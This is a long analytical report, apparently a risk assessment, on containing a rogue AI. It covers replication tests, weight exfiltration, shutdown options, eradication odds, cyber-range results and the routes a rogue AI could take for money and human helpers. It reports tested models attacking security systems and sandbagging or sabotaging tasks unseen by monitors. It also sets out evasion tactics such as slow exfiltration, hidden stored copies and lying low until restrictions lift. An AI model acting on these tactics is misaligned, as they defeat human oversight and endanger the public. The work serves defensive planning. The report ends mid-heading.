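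AISI has tested models on separate parts of self-replication since 2023. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to manage this in real conditions. AISI also cautions that a model that can do every task separately might still fail to combine them.

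Those results are more than a year old, and the agents of 2026 are more capable. iTnews reports that in AISI's July test, run on the live internet, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six network-service providers and solved four of the puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups. So at least some of the early steps work in practice. No agent is known to have kept a large model running in secret for months.

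Copying the weights may be noticeable. If they take up one terabyte, sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. A company that watches its outgoing traffic could spot this, but an AI that sent the file at a hundredth of that speed would need only nine days and would be much less conspicuous.

Running many copies is much harder to hide. Karnofsky assumes that each copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second. A current AI chip performs about 10^15, so 300,000 copies, a number that fits the baseline adversary, would need 30,000 chips working at full capacity. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, this would cost about $1.4 million a day. The baseline AI's few million dollars would last only two or three days, so it would have to steal most of its computing power or earn more than $500 million a year. Cloud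 companies notice unpaid bills, and owners of expensive chips tend to notice unauthorized use.

A stored copy, by contrast, is a file on a disk that uses almost no electricity and costs a few dollars a month to keep. Engineers might therefore stop nearly all the running copies and still not know how many stored ones remain.

### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three methods that the United States might use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. The paper assumes that the AI could survive without human maintainers, which makes this AI a harder opponent than the baseline adversary at tier 1.

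The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts through a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy many small components. But one detonation produces a field of more than 75% of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. For a tenth of the world's land, the number would be

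150,000,000 km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

They would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

For this to work, four assumptions have to hold:

- the pulse disables the electronics that the AI uses
- the United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them
- the damage hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back
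- no other nuclear power retaliates

The first assumption is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse's field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody can find out how well they would survive without setting off a real pulse. The third assumption is weak because the pulse could wreck the power grid that hospitals and the defenders themselves depend on, while the AI might recover from backups. The problem with the fourth is that other governments would see what looked exactly like a nuclear first strike. Vermeer adds that if the authorities know which data centres to target, they would do better to cut the power. They would therefore be most tempted to use a pulse when they didn't know where the AI was, but they would also need the most detonations in that case.

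Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly but would still disrupt banks, utilities and emergency services. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | What Washington would have to do | How an AI might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing: the largest networks stop telling others how to reach them | Control nearly all of these networks at once, most of them probably foreign | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
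| Name servers: operators switch off the top level of the system that turns website names into numeric addresses | Take control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | Use the numeric addresses directly |
| Exchange points: crews disconnect the buildings where networks meet | Send thousands of people to hundreds of sites worldwide | Use private cables, satellites and links within countries |

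The name servers look like the easiest target because the three foreign operators are in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). But if the servers were shut down, most lookups would probably still work for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the directory. An AI might also have little need for names, which exist for people's convenience.

Disconnecting exchange points would have a more lasting effect. There are more than 1,000 of them and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, so Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to be useful. But he thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Slower connections would make it harder for an AI to move its weights, though short instructions to existing copies could still get through.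 None of the three methods removes the AI from machines it already occupies, and engineers would have to hunt for those machines without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. They would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could delete them. Ideally they would contain an off switch for people to use afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. A "hunter/killer" AI would delete the rogue AI wherever it found it. Vermeer suspects that such a program could not be both strong enough to win and restricted enough for humans to control. The hunter/killer's main advantage would be hardware, since it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find.

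He considers these tools more promising than the other two options, though highly speculative. He also suggests combining them with an internet shutdown, sending the tools out first and then cutting connections. The order matters because programs that spread over networks can't reach disconnected machines.

These conclusions are bleak partly because Vermeer considered only methods that one country could use alone with worldwide effect. That excludes isolating parts of a network or cutting power to particular data centres, which he says are likely to be critical to any overall strategy. His findings are therefore a good argument against relying on one dramatic action, but a much weaker one against thousands of ordinary actions by cooperating governments and companies.

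### Choosing how much to shut down

Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework is an attempt to match the response to the danger. Gruetzemacher ranks the five things that an AI at global scale depends on roughly by how much harm people would suffer if the authorities shut them down, from data centres (the least) through networks, robots and factories to power. He then defines three classes of response:

- Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Staff might isolate one system or watch it more closely.
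- Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure. Authorities might close groups of data centres, disable robots or cut networks.
- Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown that includes power and factories. It could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

He expects few cases between the first two, because an AI that has escaped from one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three others. This fits the hardware calculation, since 30,000 stolen chips would probably be scattered among many owners.

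The framework also separates accidents from attacks. If AI systems set one another off by accident, as trading programs do in a stock-market crash, the right tool is a circuit breaker, which acts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, like the automatic shutdown in a nuclear reactor. People can reset it after finding the cause. Gruetzemacher thinks that companies and regulators could install such breakers now with little political difficulty. A hostile AI adapts to what people do, so he recommends escalation, in which officials approve increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

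If officials escalate gradually against an AI that is watching, each mild step warns it that a harsher one is coming and gives it time to move. The idea of escalation comes from nuclear strategy, where the warning is deliberate because it gives the other government a chance to back down. Gruetzemacher says his version is more about keeping the response proportionate and properly authorised. Those are good reasons to plan the steps in advance, but once officials know the AI is hostile, they may do better to take several steps at once.

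His rule for when to escalate has a similar problem. It justifies severe measures when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage the measures would cause. If officials count only the damage so far, an AI that does little visible harm while it prepares will never cross the threshold. The rule works better if they count expected damage. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $1 trillion and reduce the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by five percentage points. The shutdown would be justified even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone, because it would prevent an expected $2.5 trillion in damage.

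### Containment without eradication

If governments lift the restrictions while working copies survive, society faces the same threat again, or a worse one, because the AI may have learned from its defeat. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that stores pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their controls, it reassembles the AI.

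Large malware outbreaks have followed a similar pattern. Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day it generated a list of web addresses to check for instructions. A coalition of security companies and internet registries blocked or registered those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. This largely prevented the creators from sending instructions, but it did not clean the infected computers, and millions still carried the worm two years later.

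The police went further against Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware. In January 2021, after more than two years of investigation, authorities in eight countries seized control of its servers. They then sent the infected computers an update that removed the program in April. But people who knew how to rebuild the network were still free, and by November criminals were spreading a new version. A rogue AI would not need such people, because a single stored copy would have all the skills to start again.

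The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives an idea of how fast computers can be repaired when nobody is resisting. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to fix many of the machines by hand. The company reported that 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99% after ten. That was fast for so many owners, but they all knew something was wrong and wanted to fix it. People who didn't know their computers held a hidden copy of an AI would have no such reason to act.

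Finding 99% of the copies would be a great achievement for a repair crew but might achieve very little against an AI. If there are N stored copies and the searchers find each one independently with probability f, the chance that they find them all is

P(eradication) = f^N

With 1,000 copies and a 99.9% chance of finding each, this is about 37%. With 10,000 copies it is less than 0.01%.

Fortunately, a surviving copy still needs hardware before it can do anything. Let R be the average number of new copies that each running copy starts before someone stops it. If a copy starts another every ten days on average and the authorities stop each one after an average of five days, R is 0.5. As long as R is below 1, one surviving copy leads to an average total of

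1 ÷ (1 − R) copies

including itself. That is 2 copies if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Above 1, the number can grow until the AI runs out of machines. Governments could therefore lift most restrictions before they had found every stored file, provided that cloud companies and chip owners kept catching new copies quickly. They would have to be sure that R stayed below 1 after the restrictions ended, and an AI that understood the plan might lie low to make them think so.

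According to Gruetzemacher, the only sure alternative is to keep some restrictions permanently or replace the computers and networks where the AI might be hiding. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

Removing every copy of an AI would be hopeless if its developer had ever published the weights, and keeping them secret may protect society only for a limited time. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Removing every copy of a hostile AI would get rid of its goals, but people might soon be able to download another model with much the same abilities.

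### Estimated containment times

The estimates below are judgements for the baseline adversary, which has already left its developer's machines. The times run from the shutdown order until the AI can no longer spread or act effectively, assuming a workable method exists. Low, central and high mean the same as before. The last column combines the chance that such a method exists with the chance that engineers finish the shutdown before the AI entrenches itself, which again takes 90 days on average.

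| Tier | Low | Central | High | Workable method exists | Contained in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 days | 14 days | 47 days | 95% | 78% |
| 2 | 7 days | 45 days | 150 days | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 18 days | 120 days | 400 days | 30% | 10% |

For tier 1, the average time is 14 ÷ 0.69, or about 20 days, so the last column is 0.95 × 90 ÷ (90 + 20) = 0.78. The central figure is four days longer than it took to recover almost completely from the CrowdStrike outage. Far fewer machines can run a large AI than crashed in that outage, but their owners may not know they are hosting one, and the AI will keep moving between machines.

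A tier 2 AI would probably have prepared reserves in countries that are slow to cooperate, and shutting it down might take several rounds. The estimated chance of a workable method is as high as 70% mainly because the AI would still depend on chips and power stations that people operate. Vermeer's pessimism applies most directly to tier 3, where the AI might have built hardware that nobody else knows about. There is almost no evidence for the 30% estimate at that tier.

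Eradication is much less likely. Even after successful containment, the chance of removing every copy within a year is perhaps 20% at tier 1, 5% at tier 2 and 1% at tier 3. Defence could still succeed, because people can remain in control while copies survive, but they would have to watch for those copies for years.

The probability of an effective response, r, is the product of the chances of noticing the AI, deciding in time and containing it. It is about 39% at tier 1, 10% at tier 2 and 1% at tier 3. If containment were instant and certain, r would be 50%, 26% and 13%. Better shutdown methods would therefore raise r by about the same number of percentage points at each tier, but the proportional increase would be largest for the strongest AI.

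## How computer networks would hold, with and without defensive AI

An AI could attack through computer networks sooner than by any other route, because it already runs on them and needs no laboratory, weapon or accomplice. Researchers also have more test results for this route than for any other. The estimate for each route needs one probability with a timely response and one without.

### Disruption and irrecoverable harm

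An attack through computer networks does irrecoverable harm only if it stops people from keeping or regaining control of their institutions. Several large countries would have to lose electricity, water, finance or military command for so long that their governments stopped working. Past cyberattacks have fallen well short of this. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by operating substations by hand. In 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

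Staff can reinstall software in days, but a large power transformer can take two years or more to replace. Physical damage is possible over a network, as researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 when they wrecked a generator with computer commands. An AI could also attack again after each repair. If A is the average time from a repair to the next successful attack, and R is the average repair time, then the share of time a site is out of service is

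R ÷ (A + R)

If the AI attacks a site again 30 days after each repair, the site is down 9% of the time when repairs take three days and 91% of the time when they take 300 days. To cause a lasting outage, an AI therefore has to destroy equipment at many sites or keep attacking. A timely response would stop the repeat attacks.

Each of the four systems has some fallback. Water companies can work many pumps and valves by hand. Many American banks store a nightly copy of customers' balances in a vault disconnected from their other systems, though an AI that had been altering records for months would have corrupted the copies too. Armed forces can use radios and couriers, so they would probably lose command for long only if officers could no longer tell genuine orders from forged ones. Losing electricity would be the most dangerous because the other three systems depend on it. But an AI at tier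 1 or 2 needs the grid too, so it has good reason to avoid a long blackout, although it might threaten one.

### What AI agents can do to a simulated network

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks without human help. In the range The Last Ones, the agent starts inside a company's network and must steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

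AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better and also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment. Cooling Tower is the more relevant test for power and water systems.

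No one was defending either range, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and that its chances against well-defended ones were unknown.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with three separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberate route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the research zone in every run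 they completed.

| Model | Range | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

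GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At the lower price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts, so a rogue AI could afford to attack many networks.

The Zero Energy test still differed from an attack on a well-defended company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Most importantly, the range had no security team to respond to an alarm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh,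 the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

A security team would have had about 15 hours to stop the median run. Mandiant's median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, is 14 days, or about 22 times as long. Many organisations would therefore have been too slow, though a team that watches its network around the clock might have been in time. Much depends on how well the agent hides, an ability that has improved less in the newest models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded at evasion 52% of the time in the company's tests, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

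### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human experts' working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute limit would grow to 45 minutes within a year at the slower rate and to about an hour and a half at the faster one.

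Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI's six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. AISI doesn't know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has timed human experts on only a few of them. But it also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

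On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model this rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets two conditions, either of which is enough:

- without human help, the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many hardened, critical real-world systems
- the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal

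OpenAI's experts found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On flaws that became public after its training data ended, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

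Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies probably mean different things by "hardened". Together, their results put the best models of late 2026 at the top of tier 1 for hacking, and perhaps in tier 2 for finding flaws.

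### The race between finding and fixing flaws

A flaw is useful to an attacker from the time the attacker learns of it until the machine's owner installs a fix. The offence–defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker, therefore depends heavily on how fast owners install fixes. On average,

open flaws = flaws found per year × years until the owner installs the fix

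Suppose people find ten serious flaws a year in a web server and ten in an old controller at a waterworks. The server's owner installs each fix after about five weeks (0.1 years). The waterworks takes two years because it has to stop the pumps to install one. On average, the server then has one known but unfixed flaw and the controller has 20. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and the server's owner also installs fixes ten times faster, the server still has one. If the waterworks still takes two years, the controller has 200.

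That last figure assumes that there are always more flaws to find. Old equipment rarely gets new software, so the controller might have only 100 flaws in total. Let d be the yearly rate at which people or AIs discover each flaw and f the yearly rate at which the owner fixes a known one. With exponentially distributed times, the number of open flaws after t years is

100 × d/(d − f) × (e^(−ft) − e^(−dt))

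A two-year average wait for a fix means f = 0.5. If discovering a flaw took ten years on average before AI and takes one year now, d rises from 0.1 to 1.

| Years from start | Open flaws, old discovery speed | Open flaws, ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 48 |
| 3 | 13 | 35 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

Faster discovery makes the controller more dangerous for about five years and safer after that. A rogue AI attack in late 2026 would come early in those five years. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows every flaw as soon as anyone finds it, which is pessimistic. It also assumes that every owner eventually installs the fixes, which is optimistic because some never do.

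The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that become more vulnerable. In December, Haigh advised dealing with flaws within hours and taking equipment offline if nobody can update or monitor it, and acknowledged that none of this was new. A waterworks can't always follow this advice, since disconnecting a controller may mean sending someone to every pumping station.

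### What defensive AI has fixed so far

Many reports of success count the flaws that an AI has found. New Zealand's NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws. Counts of fixes are smaller. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 fixes for them. In October 2025, Google reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. In May 2026, one of Microsoft's monthly updates covered 16 flaws that the company's AI system had helped find, according to *AI cybersecurity updates for MDASH, Mythos, and GPT-5.5* (2026), an unofficial copy of a Verge item.

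AISI tried several models on a copy of its own systems, and each found something worth fixing. Such work probably makes widely used software safer each month. But these figures count fixes that developers have written, and a fix protects a waterworks only once its staff install it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants in a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts blamed slow adoption mainly on regulation, the cost of fitting new tools into old systems and the flood of alerts analysts already face. Some still expected AI to help defenders close flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

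AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and responding to them. The evidence so far is mostly about hardening. On detection, SecurityBrief reports that current models fell well short of acting as stand-alone defenders in a benchmark by Simbian. Simbian sells AI security tools, which makes this unwelcome result more believable. GCHQ is developing an AI-powered "cyber shield" for the UK, according to CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI 'unstoppable force'*, but it isn't finished, so it adds nothing to the defences of late 2026.

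### Whether trustworthy AI could stop a rogue one

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that good AI systems will protect society from bad ones, though many people expect them to. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He thinks that attackers have the advantage in many fields, that people won't trust even a good AI with enough power to defend them, and that responsible owners will be reluctant to use it aggressively.

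Those owners have good legal reason to hesitate. If a rogue AI breaks into a stranger's server and runs there, a security company's AI cannot legally break in after it without permission. A police force could get a warrant, but only for machines on its own territory, and an army that deleted files in another country might start a war. Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, would be likely to work, and he doubts that anyone would carry them out.

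His argument about attackers is more convincing for weapons than for software. A city can't make itself immune to nuclear weapons, but a software company can remove a flaw permanently and send the fix to a billion machines at almost no cost. Distrust is the more serious problem on networks. A defending AI loses much of its speed if it has to ask a person before disconnecting each machine, but if it can act without asking, one mistake could shut down a hospital.

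Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, but not certain, that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. If this hypothesis is true, the AIs that people rely on for protection could cooperate with one another to take over. He also doubts that people helped only by fairly weak AIs could reliably stop a full superintelligence. At tier 1 the hypothesis is almost certainly false, because people can defeat an AI of roughly human ability by cutting off its power or hardware. At tier 3 it may well be true, which would be bad for a society that has to rely on today's tools.

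Defenders, though, have far more computers. If one developer set aside 1% of the 320 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation for defence, those copies would outnumber the baseline adversary's by about ten to one. The extra copies would help most with checking what other AIs do. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs only five forbidden actions to escape. If overseers check one action in a thousand, there is a 99.5% chance that they check none of the five. If they had enough trustworthy AIs to check half of all actions, that chance would fall to 3%. The checkers would still have to recognise a forbidden action and block it in time.

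Defenders also have the source code of their own systems, legal access to them and, sometimes, earlier access to the best models. OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access for defensive work next. This head start is short, because open models now trail closed ones in cyber skills by less than the six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025, while the waterworks in the example needs two years. A head start also doesn't help against a rogue AI that is itself the newest model.

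In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software and better protection against pandemics, ahead of those that help attackers. In a 2025 reply to the scenario *AI 2027*, he argued that cybersecurity will eventually strongly favour defenders. The controller example supports his argument over a ten-year period, but his programme depends on work that society has mostly not done yet.

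RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that if attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still contribute, such as insiders, niche skills and attacks on physical equipment through computers. Power stations and waterworks would then become more attractive targets as ordinary software improves.

### When the defending AI shares the attacker's flaws

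The most capable AI available to defenders could easily be another copy of the model that went rogue. If training gave that model a hidden goal, the defending copy probably has it too. It might deliberately ignore an intrusion or leave a gap in a fix. A different model may be loyal but have the same blind spots.

A simple calculation shows when using such a defender is still worthwhile. Suppose the rogue AI has a 20% chance of success on the network route if defenders use no AI. A loyal defending AI cuts this to 8%, while a disloyal one raises it to 40% because it already has access everywhere. If c is the probability of disloyalty, using the AI helps as long as

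8% × (1 − c) + 40% × c < 20%

which means that c must be below 37.5%. The threshold is high because a loyal AI helps a great deal in this example. If it cut the chance only to 18%, c would have to be below about 9%.

Developers can't yet measure c with any confidence. OpenAI set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that when researchers told Astra to try, it could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing and could sometimes sabotage tasks undetected. A disloyal model would also have a strong reason to behave well in tests like these, and OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

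Defenders can reduce the danger by using models from several developers, limiting what each may do, and giving them work that people can check. For example, engineers can test a fix before installing it, and a sound fix keeps working even if the AI that wrote it later turns out to be disloyal. An AI that can disconnect machines in an emergency is much harder to supervise, because nobody has time to check its decisions.

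### Estimates for the network route

Each figure below is a judgement of how likely the AI is to do irrecoverable harm through networks alone. The last column shows how the middle figure would change if defenders had no AI tools.

| Tier | Timely response | No timely response | No timely response, no defensive AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | 15% | 50% | 50% |

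The tier 1 figures are low because of Ukraine's experience. Russia has a strong motive and capable hackers, who have been attacking Ukraine's power grid since 2015, but missiles and drones have done almost all the lasting damage. A tier 1 AI would have many more hackers than Russia, and the Zero Energy result suggests that it could break into most companies it chose. It would still have to keep power, water, finance or command out of action in several countries at once, while repair crews who can work by hand tried to restore them.

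At tier 2 the AI could prepare attacks on many kinds of industrial equipment in advance and time them to delay repairs. The estimate is only 25% because the AI would still need the power grid. Defensive AI makes less difference than at tier 1, since the defenders' tools would be weaker than the attacker and might share its goals. At tier 3 the AI may have its own source of power and no longer need the grid. The 50% estimate for this tier mostly reflects ignorance.

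The chance of an effective response in time was about 39% at tier 1, 10% at tier 2 and 1% at tier 3. Weighting the first two columns by these chances gives an overall chance of irrecoverable harm through networks of about 5%, 23% and 50%, respectively. Better evidence about physical damage would change the tier 2 figure most. If AI agents began to succeed regularly against industrial control systems with a security team on duty, 25% would be too low.

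## What police could do about money, accomplices and persuasion

An AI can rent a server over the internet, but it can't sign for a delivery, appear in person at a bank or replace a broken power supply. At tiers 1 and 2 it needs people for such tasks and money to pay them. It also needs some people to leave it alone, such as an official who would otherwise approve a shutdown. This route leads to irrecoverable harm if so many officials, soldiers, engineers or voters act for the AI that governments can no longer remove it, or no longer want to.

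Police and counter-intelligence services can do more here than on any other route. The threat of prison can deter an AI's human accomplices, such as someone who keeps its computers in a spare room, even though it can't deter the AI. The best evidence on what gets past the police comes from North Korea, which has spent years evading sanctions through theft and false identities. Its record is a rough lower bound on what a tier 1 AI could get away with, because the AI could do what North Korea's hackers do in many more places at once.

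### Stolen money

In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4% of the money was frozen and that investigators had lost track of 28%. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the thieves made thousands of transfers to overwhelm the people tracing the money. Exchanges can freeze it only at certain points, such as when a thief converts it to bitcoin, and the opportunity soon passes.

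In 2026, hackers carried out a much larger theft, taking about $6.36 billion from Binance, another exchange, most of it within 20 minutes, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. About $3 billion (47%) was later frozen. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's thefts since 2017 at $12.8 billion, $7.4 billion of it in 2026. TRM sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

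The baseline adversary would need about $500 million a year to rent chips for all its copies. After the freeze, the Binance thieves still had about $3.4 billion, enough for more than six years of that rent if they could spend all of it.

The FBI does better with ordinary fraud. In 2025 its Recovery Asset Team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved in 3,900 cases, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026). But Americans lost about $21 billion to cybercrime that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and the frozen money equals only about 3% of that.

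If the authorities freeze a share f of whatever an AI steals, it has to steal 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much to end up with the same amount. At the FBI team's rate of 58%, that is 2.4 times as much. An AI that is good at stealing could make up the difference. Spending the money is harder to hide than stealing it, because banks have to check their customers' identities and a seller of thousands of chips needs a delivery address. An AI would get round these checks by paying someone to pass them.

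### Hired helpers and deceived employers

North Korea's IT workers, who take remote jobs under false names, already rely on hired help. American employers usually mail a laptop to a new employee, so the workers need someone in the United States to receive it. Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman kept the laptops at her home in Arizona, installed software that let the workers control them from abroad, and filled out identity forms. She charged $176,850, roughly 1% of the $17 million the scheme brought in over about three years.

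Other cases followed the same pattern. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that two men's operation used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get workers into more than 100 companies. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities for use at 40 companies received five years in prison.

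An AI could do the programming itself, so it would need only the identity and the laptop host, not the workers. Once hired, it would have a login and colleagues who trusted it. All those employers had some kind of hiring process, and it didn't keep the workers out.

The hosts are also the scheme's weak point. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* describes two men whose separate operations affected almost 70 companies, so arresting one host can end dozens of false jobs. The Justice Department says they were the seventh and eighth hosts sentenced within five months, so American investigators now know what to look for. But an AI that learned from these cases would spread its laptops among many more hosts.

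### How much cybercrime police can pursue

Most online crime never reaches a court. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* counts 55,576 computer misuse offences, such as hacking and spreading viruses, in the year to March 2025. The national fraud bureau referred 2,202 to police forces, and 61 ended in a charge or summons. That is about one charge or summons for every 900 recorded offences, compared with about one in 220 for fraud.

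An official survey suggests that victims report only about one computer misuse offence in 14, according to Turner in *ONS*. Combining the two figures gives roughly one charge for every 13,000 offences. This is only a rough guide, because some charges relate to earlier years, London's police submitted incomplete data, and other agencies that lead investigations don't have to report their results. The Home Office postponed the following year's figures while the police moved to a new reporting system.

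Police staffing has not kept up with fraud and computer misuse. IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis of official data, which found that these offences rose by 88% in five years while specialist staff rose by 31%. Each full-time member of staff handled an average of 448 offences.

These figures describe what police do about thousands of mostly small crimes by unrelated criminals. A government that knew it was fighting a rogue AI would move detectives from other work and stop caring whether each case could end in a conviction. The figures are a fair guide to an AI's chances of going unpunished before anyone detects it, but they greatly understate what police could do afterwards.

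Some police methods also work without an arrest. In the FBI's Operation Level Up, agents look for people who are losing money to cryptocurrency scams and warn them. The operation has reached more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Police could warn the AI's unwitting helpers in the same way.

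### Why a larger network is more likely to leak

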